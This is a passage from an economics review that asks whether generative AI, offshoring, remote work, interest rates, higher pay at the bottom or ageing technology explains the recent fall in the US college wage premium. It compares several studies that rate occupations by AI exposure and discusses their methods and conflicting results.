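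In a later study, *The Impact of Outsourcing and High-Technology Capital on Wages*, Feenstra and Hanson (1999) measured outsourcing by imports of intermediate inputs and technology by spending on equipment such as computers. They used nonproduction workers, such as managers and engineers, to represent skilled labour. In their main estimate for 1979–1990, computers explain about 35 percent of the rise in these workers' relative wage and outsourcing explains 15 percent. Both shares are higher in other versions of the estimate.

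The split depends on an assumption about prices. In the working-paper version, *Productivity Measurement and the Impact of Trade and Technology on Wages*, high-technology equipment other than computers mattered most if productivity had no effect on an industry's prices. When Feenstra and Hanson allowed prices to respond, computers mattered most, and their effect was 50 percent larger than that of outsourcing. Even with direct measures of imports and equipment, which the canonical model does not use, they could not rank the causes without an assumption about prices.

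Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues (2014), in *The Wage Effects of Offshoring*, matched Danish workers to their employers and to each firm's trade by product and country. They followed the same people in the same jobs as their employers offshored more or less, and used outside influences on trade to separate the effect of trade from that of the firm's own fortunes. Offshoring raised the pay of high-skilled workers and lowered that of low-skilled workers, while exporting raised pay for everyone. The net effect varied a good deal among workers with the same level of skill, partly because it depended on their tasks.

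This history doesn't settle what offshoring does today. Kovak, Oldenski and Sly note in *Labor Market Effects of Offshoring* that economists disagree even on whether offshoring helps or harms workers at home overall.

### When office work moves abroad

If firms move graduates' work abroad, the graduate wage premium should fall. Engineers in Bangalore who work for an American company add to its supply of graduate labour, but the American household survey doesn't count them. In the formula, they therefore appear as a fall in demand for graduates at home, just as uncounted AI would.

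*Services Across Borders* (Patnaik, 2026) models how firms choose between doing all the work in their home country, outsourcing some tasks and setting up a "global capability center", a large office abroad staffed by their own employees. In the paper's illustration, foreign staff cost 40 percent as much as home staff and do 80 percent of the tasks, and coordinating the teams raises labour costs by 35 percent. The cost per unit is then 1.35 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 70 percent of the cost of doing everything at home. If better coordination cuts the extra cost to 20 percent, this falls to about 62 percent. In the model, only the most productive firms set up such offices, because the fixed cost is high.

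In Patnaik's model, there is also a limit to this, because foreign pay rises as more firms hire abroad. If it reached 60 percent of home pay, the cost ratio in the illustration would rise back to 0.92. These numbers show how the mechanism works and are not estimates of actual savings. But the model explains why offshoring could have grown after 2020 without AI, since firms learned during the pandemic to manage people they rarely met.

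Some hiring data fit the offshoring explanation. According to Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), American employers have added staff faster abroad than at home for seven years. Since 2019, jobs well suited to remote work have grown 42 percent faster abroad, while other jobs have grown at the same rate in both places. Revelio, which sells workforce data, gets much of it from online profiles, so its coverage of foreign workers may have changed over time.

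Offshoring could explain a log point or so of the fall in the premium, but explaining all of it would take an implausibly large number of foreign staff. The United States has roughly 65 million employed graduates. If foreign staff are perfect substitutes for them and σ is 1.6, another million abroad adds about 1.5 percent to the supply of graduate labour and lowers the premium by about 1 log point. If supply and demand at home otherwise grew at the same pace, the full fall of 5.1 log points would require about 5.5 million more graduate-level staff abroad within four years. India's whole IT and outsourcing industry employs a little over 4 million people (Betai and Chen, 2026, *Automation without Borders*).

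### Offshoring or AI?

Offshoring and AI tend to affect the same jobs. In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder ranked occupations by how easily someone could do the work from far away, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could move abroad. Blinder found almost no link between this score and workers' education. The score depended on whether the job required a person to be in a particular place. Workers abroad can send contracts, spreadsheets and code electronically, and a language model can also produce them. When a firm writes down what a task involves and how to check the result, the task becomes easier to hand to a foreign office or to software.

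Comparing jobs by AI exposure alone will therefore attribute some effects of offshoring to AI. Oldenski (2019) points out that technology has made services easier to offshore, which makes the effects of technology and offshoring hard to separate even in principle.

If American firms are moving graduate work abroad, imports of services and foreign headcount should rise as hiring at home weakens. But if AI is doing the work, demand for foreign staff who do the same tasks should fall too.

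Betai and Chen tested the second possibility on a large online marketplace for freelance work, where 91 percent of transactions cross a border. They used a language model to score more than 2,700 skills by how well AI could do the work. Programming, proofreading and translation scored high, and firefighting and sculpture scored low. They compared contracts from before and after ChatGPT's release, between January 2022 and December 2024. At average exposure to AI, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 percent. They report the fall in contract value as both 43 and 53 percent, but their coefficient implies that the 53 is in log points, which would be a fall of about 41 percent. Contracts with workers in developed countries did not change significantly.

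AI therefore seems to have reduced one kind of offshoring. But freelance contracts are unusually easy to cancel, and firms can replace a one-off translation with software more easily than they can replace a permanent team.

Net hiring has also slowed at larger Indian suppliers. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, a study of Indian IT services firms, finds that annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 percent of staff at firms whose work is highly exposed to AI, but held near 7.7 percent at engineering firms with low exposure. AI is a plausible explanation, but American clients may also have moved work from these suppliers to their own offices in India. Axis Bank's *Services exports resilient despite tourism drag, AI risks not imminent* (2026) reports that such offices have grown faster than the IT services firms.

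India's total exports do not suggest that foreign office work is disappearing. Dhanam reports that the country's software exports rose 30 percent after ChatGPT's launch, though foreign direct investment lagged behind. Axis Bank puts growth in India's net services surplus at 15 percent in the 2026 financial year, to $217 billion. In the Philippines, call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million in ten years, according to Fortune. The economist Torsten Slok wrote that AI's effects would appear first in unemployment in India and the Philippines, and that unemployment had fallen in both. That is a weak test for India, where outsourcing employs a tiny share of several hundred million workers.

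Offshoring of office work has probably continued since 2022, with AI taking over some of its simplest tasks. AI could still be partly responsible for any growth in jobs abroad, because translation and coding tools can make foreign staff more useful to American firms. The cleanest evidence would come from changes in offshoring that had nothing to do with AI. Britta Glennon studied one such change, American limits on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, and found that companies created at least 0.3 jobs abroad for each application the government denied, according to Quartz's *H-1B restrictions are pushing companies to offshore jobs*. Researchers could compare graduate pay at firms that won and lost the visa lottery, but they would have to allow for refused applicants also dropping out of the American supply of graduates.

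### Remote work

Katz puts the share working remotely at about 40 percent for college workers and under 10 percent for high-school workers. If graduates accept lower pay in exchange for working at home, the premium falls even though employers want as many of them as before. For example, if remote workers give up 5 percent of their pay and the gap in remote work is 30 percentage points, the premium falls by about 1.5 log points. With σ at 1.6, the formula then gives a demand shift of −2.4.

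Remote work could explain the whole fall in the premium only if remote workers gave up about 17 percent of their pay. The timing does not fit either. Remote work spread in 2020, so it should have lowered the premium soon afterwards, but the hourly premium was as high in 2022 as in 2015.

Remote work could have a slower effect through junior staff, who need more supervision and learn from the people around them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) model a firm in which each junior takes up some of a senior's time and may later become a senior. Working from home makes supervision harder and promotion slower, so the firm hires fewer juniors. When pay can adjust, senior pay tends to rise and junior pay to fall. The average graduate's pay could rise or fall.

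Lambert and Schindler test the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They score each occupation for AI exposure and for remote work, measured by the share of advertisements in 2021–22 that offered it. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations, with software developers near the top on both and janitors near the bottom.

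They use difference-in-differences to compare how junior hiring changed after 2022 in occupations with higher and lower scores. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each score.

| Score and level of comparison | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, states and occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
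| AI, states and occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, firms and occupations | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, firms and occupations | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The remote-work score and the AI score each seem to explain the decline when used alone. When the regression includes both, remote work keeps most of its effect, but the AI effect shrinks by about 70 percent. For job advertisements asking for three years of experience or less, the AI effect changes sign.

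Lambert and Schindler also checked firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22. Their junior share fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than that of firms with similar exposure scores. The AI score could simply be a poorer measure, so they simulated data in which AI caused the entire effect. The AI score had to be implausibly noisy before the results wrongly pointed to remote work in even 5 percent of trials. However, using a different pair of scores reverses the ranking of AI and remote work for new hires within firms.

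Another problem, besides random noise, is that firms that already ran their work through documents and video calls may have been the first to adopt AI. The remote-work score would then track actual AI use better than the AI score does, and the regression would attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler had no measure of actual AI adoption at this scale. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, remote work and AI are steps in the same process, and a regression that splits the effect between them is hard to interpret.

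The estimated effect of remote work on graduate pay is small. Temple University economist Joshua Mask finds that people who entered remote-exposed occupations after 2020 earn about 2 percent less, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Six years of entrants make up about 15 percent of graduate workers, so even if all of them were in such occupations, average graduate pay would be only 0.3 percent lower.

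So remote work is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for weak junior hiring, but it is a weak explanation for most of the fall in the premium. Azar and colleagues still find lower pay in AI-exposed jobs after controlling for remote work.

### Interest rates and the hiring correction

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and some industries had already hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. Less educated workers usually lose more jobs in a recession, so the business cycle could explain a fall in demand for graduates only if the slump was centred on office work. It does seem to have been. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had cut jobs on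 net over three years, although the economy grew. These industries normally add jobs outside recessions.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that interest rates explain the weak hiring better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They analysed 238 million American job postings and found that postings in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. About 38 percent of people in those occupations work in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Postings in exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, before generative AI could have been the reason.

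*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet responded by showing how a general hiring freeze could produce the same pattern. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so the 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members while older groups stay about the same size.

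A hiring freeze would also partly hide a fall in the premium unless the pay series adjusts for age, because fewer young, lower-paid graduates would be in work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, dispute the link to interest rates. Using estimates from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and co-authors, they find that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 paper for the opposite point, because it found that rate rises hit workers in easily automated jobs harder. The paper predates ChatGPT, so those jobs may not be the ones that language models can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the 2020 estimates are less detailed by occupation and do not separate young workers.

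They concede that other causes probably contributed to the earlier fall, because the relative decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for everything that affects a whole firm in a given month. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar view from unemployment insurance records, in which the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, find that hiring slowed generally after ChatGPT's release, with little sign of a separate decline due to AI.

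The interest-rate explanation is strongest for hiring in 2022 and 2023. It is weaker for the premium, which seems to have fallen mostly after that. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, and a correction for over-hiring should end once firms have shed the extra staff. Pay may respond a year or two after hiring, so this timing doesn't rule the explanation out. But if the premium keeps falling long after rates have come down, the explanation becomes much less plausible.

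### Higher pay at the bottom

The pay gap can also narrow because non-graduates' pay rises. As the economy reopened after the pandemic, employers in restaurants, shops and warehouses competed for scarce workers. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay rose fastest among young workers without degrees, especially those who changed employers, and that this reduced the college wage premium. They attribute these changes partly to stronger competition between employers, who had previously been able to pay low-wage workers less because few would leave.

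When competition raises non-graduates' pay, the formula records a fall in relative demand for graduates, as it can with a higher minimum wage. If competition caused all of the 3.3 percent (3.2 log point) rise in non-graduates' real pay since 2022, and nobody's hours changed, the formula would give a demand shift of about −5 with σ at 1.6. That would leave less than 2 log points of the fall in the premium to explain, roughly the fall in graduates' own real pay.

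The timing is again a problem, because the labour market was tightest in 2022, with about two vacancies for every unemployed person, and had cooled considerably by 2024. Low-paid workers may have kept their gains, but competition for them cannot easily explain why the gap continued to narrow.

Minimum wages could have had a more lasting effect. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so any recent effect must come from increases by states and cities. That makes the explanation fairly easy to test, because the premium should have fallen more in states that raised their minimum, and wage gains should be concentrated among workers earning close to it. Vogel finds that minimum wages account for part of the slowdown in demand since the 1990s, but this does not establish the size of their effect after 2022.

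Inflation is the remaining item on Katz's list. If employers adjust salaries once a year and hourly wages more often, a burst of inflation would temporarily lower graduates' relative pay. That relative pay should have recovered as inflation slowed.

### Technology that no longer needs a degree

The premium could fall simply because the technologies of the 1980s and 1990s have become ordinary. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo argue that graduates' head start with each new technology fades as the technology ages.

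*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) summarises evidence on 6,259 technologies traced through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. When a technology first appears, 57 percent of the jobs associated with it require a degree, but 80 years later 34 percent do. About 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s.

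A simplified example shows how this affects demand. Suppose all work uses either new technology, where graduates do 57 percent of the work, or old technology, where they do 34 percent. If half of all work uses new technology, graduates do 45.5 percent of the total. If the share using new technology drops to 40 percent, they do 43.2 percent. The ratio of graduates' work to other workers' work then falls by about 9 log points. With σ at 1.6, this lowers the premium by nearly 6 log points, even though neither technology has changed and no machine has replaced a worker.

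In the researchers' model, the premium stays constant when the pace of invention is steady, whether fast or slow, because the mix of old and new technologies stays the same. The premium rises for a time when invention speeds up, then falls back as the new technologies age.

However, the decline in the model is too slow to explain the years since 2022. In their draft *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) estimate that faster invention raised the premium by 25 log points between 1980 and 2010. They predict that, if the pace of invention does not change again, the premium will be halfway back to its long-run level by 2080. That is a fall of about 12 log points in 70 years, or less than 1 log point in four years if the decline is steady. They also attribute only a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980 to ageing technology. The rest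 is a residual, as in the canonical model.

AI is a new technology too, so in this model a wave of AI inventions should at first raise demand for graduates, because they would learn to use them soonest. A fall in the premium would then come from older technologies, despite AI. The model could be wrong about AI if the tools are unusually easy to learn, or if they replace the people who would have learned them.

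The explanations make different predictions about who gains and loses, and when. The table shows how each one, acting alone, would change real pay from what it would otherwise have been.

| Explanation | Graduate pay | Non-graduate pay | Timing | Data that would tell it from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring of office work | Lower, mainly in jobs that can be done remotely | Little change, or lower in call centres and clerical jobs | Gradual, with faster growth after 2020 | Service imports and American firms' foreign headcount in the same occupations |
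| Remote work | Lower for juniors, possibly higher for seniors | Little change | From 2020, with a delay for junior careers | Pay in remote and office-based teams with similar measured AI use |
| Interest rates and over-hiring | Lower in technology, finance and business services | Lower in construction and other rate-sensitive work | From 2022, with a recovery after rates fall | Pay in AI-exposed jobs at firms that depend little on borrowing |
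| Tight labour market | Little change | Higher, mostly for people who switch jobs | Strongest in 2021–23 | Vacancies and job-switching rates by state |
| Minimum wages | Little change | Higher near the legal minimum | At the date of each state increase | Premium in states with and without increases |
| Ageing technology | Slower growth | Faster growth | Slow decline from about 2010 | Degree requirements in jobs using old technology that AI barely affects |

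## Can comparing more and less AI-exposed jobs isolate AI's part?

A single pay series for the whole economy cannot separate AI's effect from the effects of interest rates, remote work and a tight labour market. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI can help. AI can do much of a proofreader's work but very little of a roofer's, so if AI is lowering pay, proofreaders' pay should have grown more slowly than roofers' since late 2022. Several teams of economists have made this kind of comparison, and their results conflict.

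### How researchers score jobs

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. For the most widely used score, Tyna Eloundou and co-authors assessed whether a large language model could greatly cut the time each task takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that meet this test, from 0 to 1. In the version that Frank and colleagues use, construction jobs average 0.07 and computer and mathematical jobs average 0.74.

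Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans instead linked ten uses of AI, such as image generation and language modelling, to 52 human abilities, then scored each occupation by the abilities it needs. The score measures how much AI overlaps with a job, but not whether AI would replace the worker or help them.

Researchers prefer exposure scores that predate the pay changes they study. Someone who rates jobs in 2026 may already know which ones have done badly and may rate those as more exposed. Felten and co-authors published their index in 2021. GPT-4 rated the tasks for Eloundou's score in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release but before most of the pay changes.

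A job's exposure score only partly predicts whether its workers use AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compared exposure scores with a survey that asked workers in 141 occupations whether they used generative AI at work. Between 5 and 87 percent did, depending on the occupation. This share had a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou's score and 0.70 with Felten's, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. The scores are good enough to rank jobs roughly by AI use, but in many exposed jobs few people use it.

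Dominski and colleagues also built a score that changes over time. Three language models rated 99,157 small pieces of work at four stages of AI, from older machine learning to today's agents. The average occupation's score rose from 12 to 45 out of 100.

### From scores to pay

The design is a difference-in-differences, a comparison of how pay changed over time in more and less exposed jobs. Suppose that between 2022 and 2025 pay rises by 8 log points in a job with an exposure of 0.2 and by 3 log points in a job with an exposure of 0.7. The second job lost 5 log points relative to the first and has 0.5 more exposure, which is a rate of 10 log points for the whole scale from 0 to 1. With hundreds of occupations, researchers estimate this rate, β, from a regression:

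log pay = constant for the job + constant for the year + β × exposure × after

The last term, "after", is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it. In this example β is −0.10. The first constant accounts for permanent pay differences between jobs, such as programmers having always earned more than roofers. The second accounts for anything that changes pay equally in every job, such as inflation.

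Comparing pay in exposed and unexposed jobs isolates the effect of AI only if pay in both would have grown at the same rate after 2022 without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe those years without AI, so researchers check whether pay in the two kinds of job moved together before 2022.

### Lower pay in exposed office jobs

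In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar and colleagues apply this design to six sectors with a lot of office work, including information, finance and professional services. They use the official employer survey for 2018 to 2025, which covers 431 occupations in these sectors. They compare jobs within the same industry and year, and control for the share of each occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT's release.

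Pay in more and less exposed jobs moved together until 2022. The estimated coefficient on AI exposure, β, was then −0.114 in 2024 and −0.083 in 2025. The gap in exposure between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about 0.6, so the 2025 estimate means that median hourly pay fell by 4.9 percent in jobs at the 90th percentile relative to jobs at the 10th. There was no detectable change in employment.

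The size of this result depends heavily on how they weight the jobs. They give more weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their broad occupation, industry and suitability for remote work, so that the comparison relies less on differences between, say, managers and cleaners. Without these weights, β shrinks to −0.021, a fall of about 1.3 percent over the same gap in exposure. With weights calculated differently, it grows to −0.116, a fall of about 7 percent. β is negative each time, but the official data are consistent with a fall of either size.

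The estimates for new jobs use Revelio Labs' online profiles and job advertisements, and compare jobs within the same firm and year. By 2026, pay in highly exposed jobs had fallen relative to pay in barely exposed jobs, by 8.7 percent in advertisements and by 10.8 percent for new positions. The figure for new positions relies on Revelio's modelled estimates of starting pay, so the advertised figure is more direct evidence. Pay for new jobs should react first, because employers seldom cut the pay of current employees.

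Evidence from an official series on new hires is less certain. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the starting earnings of people aged 22–24 with those of people aged 35–44, in exposed and other industries. Young workers' starting earnings in exposed industries fell by 2.7 log points relative to these comparison groups, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true change could well be zero. The comparison would also miss much of any fall that affected new hires of all ages.

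Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín have become more careful about what their design shows. Their December 2025 version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, described a 4.5 percent fall in pay at exposed firms, relative to other firms, as causal evidence. But any shock that hit firms with many office workers would have produced the same result. The August 2026 version compares jobs inside the same firm and states that the result is causal only if no other shock after 2022 followed the same pattern as exposure.

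### Lower pay without lower demand?

Workers in exposed jobs also began to change employers less often. The yearly rate of moves to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference of more than a quarter of the earlier rate. The rate of leaving work altogether did not change. Azar and colleagues suggest that exposed workers have fewer good offers elsewhere, so employers can pay them less without losing them.

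If employers gained more power over pay, the formula used to separate supply from demand would show a fall in demand for graduates even though their work was worth as much as before.

Azar and colleagues use a standard rule to estimate how much workers' contribution exceeds their pay, based on how readily they leave low-paying firms. For the most exposed fifth of the workforce, the gap rose from about 10 percent before ChatGPT to 17 percent afterwards. For the least exposed fifth, it rose from about 27 to 37 percent. Taken literally, these changes would lower pay by about 6 percent in the most exposed fifth and 7 percent in the least exposed. By this rule, employers' greater power over pay therefore cannot explain why exposed jobs did worse, though Azar and colleagues treat the rule as an illustration.

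### Schooling and experience inside exposed jobs

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati, Darío Judzik and Juan Ignacio Barbiero look at what employers pay for schooling within exposed jobs. Using the household survey's hourly pay data from 2018 to June 2026, they compare the quarter of workers in the most exposed jobs on Felten's score, such as software developers and lawyers, with the quarter in the least exposed jobs, such as truck drivers and waiters.

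Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in AI-exposed jobs and 1.7 log points more in other jobs. Afterwards, the figures were 6.9 and 1.7. Adjusted for other changes, the return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points in exposed jobs (standard error 0.19). That fall narrows the pay gap between two people in the same exposed occupation, one with 16 years of schooling and one with 12, by about 2.2 log points.

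The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, fell by 0.12 log points for those 25 years in, and hardly changed around mid-career.

Levy Yeyati and co-authors explain this with two kinds of knowledge. People learn codified knowledge from books and courses, and practical judgement on the job. AI can now supply the codified kind. In the simplest version of the model, the return to schooling is proportional to E/(E + M), where E is the codified knowledge a worker brings and M is the amount AI adds. For the return to fall by 0.55 from a base of 7.5, or about 7 percent, AI would have to add only about 8 units of codified knowledge for every 100 the worker already has. Practical judgement gains value early in a career if the two kinds of knowledge complement each other, while some of the routines that older workers know become obsolete.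 The pay data fit this account, but they are not a test of whether AI expanded codified knowledge more in the jobs scored as more exposed.

The result on schooling depends on the treatment of top earners. The Census Bureau's cap on published earnings affects 11.5 percent of workers in the exposed group and 0.7 percent in the other. If the economists treat the averages the Bureau has published for these workers since 2023 as each person's actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. If they apply the old cap to every year, the fall is 0.53. The second method is better, because giving all top earners in a month the same pay hides any extra pay that the more educated among them receive. Still, a result that depends this much on one group needs to be confirmed with uncapped data. Levy Yeyati and co-authors also cite a 2026 working paper by E. Absawy that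 uses the same survey and finds a rising premium for education. They think its treatment of top earners is an important difference.

### Studies that find no fall

Dominski and colleagues use the same household survey to compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023, and find that average pay rose in exposed jobs. Graduates' real hourly earnings grew by 2.6 log points more (standard error 1.25) in occupations whose exposure had risen by one standard deviation more. One standard deviation is 12 points on their 100-point exposure scale, about the gap between the average office-support job and the average computer job.

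Dominski and colleagues attribute the rise in average pay to changes in who does these jobs. Exposed occupations came to employ fewer people under 30 and more graduates. If an office has five juniors on $20 an hour and five seniors on $40, the average is $30. If two juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to $32.50, although nobody got a raise. When Dominski and colleagues hold workers' traits fixed, the estimated change in pay is −0.09 log points (standard error 0.64). They also call the earnings result the least robust of their main findings.

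Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied actual use of AI in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, and found no change in earnings or hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years and finds no effect on intensive users, early adopters or people in early-career jobs.

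| Study | Comparison | Pay measure and end of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | High and low exposure, same industry | Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9 percent |
| Azar and colleagues | High and low exposure, same firm | Starting pay, June 2026 | −10.8 percent |
| *Practice Makes Perfect* | Top and bottom quarters of exposure | Return to a year of schooling, June 2026 | −0.55 log points |
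| Dominski and colleagues | One standard deviation more growth in exposure | Graduates' average hourly pay, June 2026 | +2.6 log points |
| Dominski and colleagues | One standard deviation more exposure, same worker traits | Hourly pay, June 2026 | −0.09 log points |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters | Monthly earnings, December 2024 | No effect |

### What could divide the results

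The Danish and American studies compare different people. Suppose AI lets accountants do more work and the going rate for all accountants falls by 4 percent. An employer will not pay more for an accountant who avoids AI than for one who uses it, so users and non-users lose the same 4 percent. Comparing these two groups would show no effect, while comparing accountants with roofers would show the full 4 percent. The Danish result therefore shows that using AI did not change a person's pay relative to similar people's pay. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI changed pay across the whole occupation.

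The Danish data also end in December 2024, and the American estimates for new jobs were largest in 2026. Slow pay-setting could be another reason for the Danish null result, but the result also holds in occupations where pay is flexible.

The results of Dominski and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Azar and colleagues, because both study American occupations. Azar and colleagues measure change from 2022, while the three-year comparison by Dominski and colleagues starts in early 2023, so it misses any earlier fall. This could matter a good deal, since Levy Yeyati and co-authors find that the return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first twelve months after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period. But the early timing is also a reason to doubt that AI caused the fall, because most offices had barely begun to use chatbots.

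Changes in who works in exposed jobs can explain the rise in average pay that Dominski and colleagues find, but they do not explain why the studies conflict. When Azar and colleagues control for new workers' education and experience, their estimate for starting pay hardly moves, from −0.140 to −0.132. The official employer survey does not record education, so a shift towards older and better-educated staff would make the fall in pay look smaller than it was.

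With worker traits held fixed, the Dominski estimate has a 95 percent interval of about −1.3 to +1.2 log points per standard deviation of exposure. A fall of 4.9 percent between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure would lie outside that interval, at roughly 2 log points per standard deviation if exposure followed a bell curve. The exposure scores and industries differ, so the comparison is rough. If the household data are right, the fall in pay for most existing workers is small. New hires may still have lost more, because they are a small share of all workers and their losses would barely change the survey average.

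Exposure scores could also point to the wrong jobs. When Azar and colleagues replace Eloundou's score with a measure of actual use, based on conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, the estimate for starting pay shrinks from −0.140 to −0.041. They regard this result as only descriptive, since people may choose to use AI more in jobs where pay is changing. They also divide the data by whether anyone in a firm's local team for an occupation lists an AI skill in an online profile. The estimate is −0.172 where someone does and −0.065 where nobody does. The larger fall where AI skills exist is consistent with AI being the cause. The smaller fall elsewhere could mean that AI lowers pay even where few people use it, or that exposed jobs had another problem.

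### Were exposed jobs already in trouble?

The main argument against an AI explanation is that exposed jobs began to do worse before ChatGPT was released, as Frank and colleagues found in unemployment insurance records. They call the release a faulty natural experiment because AI had already been improving steadily, and because employers may act on what they expect AI to do as well as on what it can already do.

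They also tested whether interest rates could explain the change. The gap in unemployment risk between exposed and other jobs closely follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate. ChatGPT appears to have a large effect when the regression leaves out interest rates, but the period after its release adds almost nothing to the explanation once the regression allows exposed jobs to react differently to the policy rate.

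This shows that interest rates could have caused the change, but not that they did, because the period of high rates nearly coincides with the period after ChatGPT's release. The regression can separate the two effects mainly by using data from the eight months before the release and the period since rates began to fall.

Frank and colleagues also found that, among graduates starting their first job before December 2022, those in more exposed occupations earned more. After that date, this advantage was about 70 percent smaller. Azar and colleagues found a change in the same direction, but both teams use Revelio's estimates of starting pay, so the results are not independent. Graduates whose courses covered more of the work that language models can do earned slightly more after ChatGPT's release, which Frank and colleagues think is hard to reconcile with AI making those skills worthless.

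Azar and colleagues answer the objection about timing in two ways. They find no separate pay trend for exposed jobs before 2022, and their comparisons within firms remove the effect of any shock that hits a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs.

Pay usually reacts to a weak job market with a delay, which weakens the first answer. If exposed jobs became harder to find in early 2022, their pay might have started to lag in 2023 or 2024 even without AI. Flat pay before 2022 would then be little help in identifying AI's effect.

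The second answer does not rule out that firms under pressure cut back more on analysts than on receptionists. Azar and colleagues therefore also compare jobs within the same occupation, where exposure differs because firms and cities employ different kinds of specialists. The estimate for starting pay goes from −0.140 to −0.220, and to −0.262 when they also remove shocks to each occupation within each firm. This is their best evidence against a general slump in office work. But these differences in exposure are often small, and they depend on how Revelio classifies job titles. The estimates are for a move from 0 to 1 on the exposure scale, so a typical difference between specialists in one occupation would change pay by much less.

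In a separate analysis of payroll data by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), young workers' employment in exposed jobs kept falling behind until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. The Lab cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

### Placebo tests

Researchers can also run a placebo test, which applies the same design to data where AI should have had no effect. If they still find an effect, something other than AI is producing it. Levy Yeyati and co-authors pretended that ChatGPT came out in January 2020 and used only data from 2018 to 2021. The return to schooling changed by −0.02 log points, which is effectively zero, so pandemic disruption did not produce a false result.

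Their other test is less reassuring. They compared the least exposed quarter of workers with the next quarter up, neither of which AI should have affected much, and the return to schooling fell by about as much as in the main result. They still trust the main comparison because, in this test, the gap had already been narrowing before ChatGPT and the change in the return to experience did not appear. But the test shows that the return to schooling can fall by this much in one group of jobs relative to another for reasons that have little to do with AI.

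Dominski and colleagues repeated their comparison for three-year periods that ended before ChatGPT's release. Pay in the jobs that would later become exposed rose by 0.69 log points, with a standard error of 0.61. This increase is not statistically different from zero, but it is about a third of the 1.94 log points they find for all workers after 2023.

A study of Beijing shows that similar earlier trends in more and less exposed places are not enough to isolate AI's effect. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. After 2022, advertised pay fell by about 14 percent in neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more exposure to AI. The main design shows no significant difference in trends in 2020 and 2021, but a second design, based on each neighbourhood's mix of industries,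 fails the same check. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, during a government crackdown on technology companies. The study controls for the crackdown, but a fall this large so soon after ChatGPT's release is hard to attribute to chatbots alone.

### Where the 28 percent comes from

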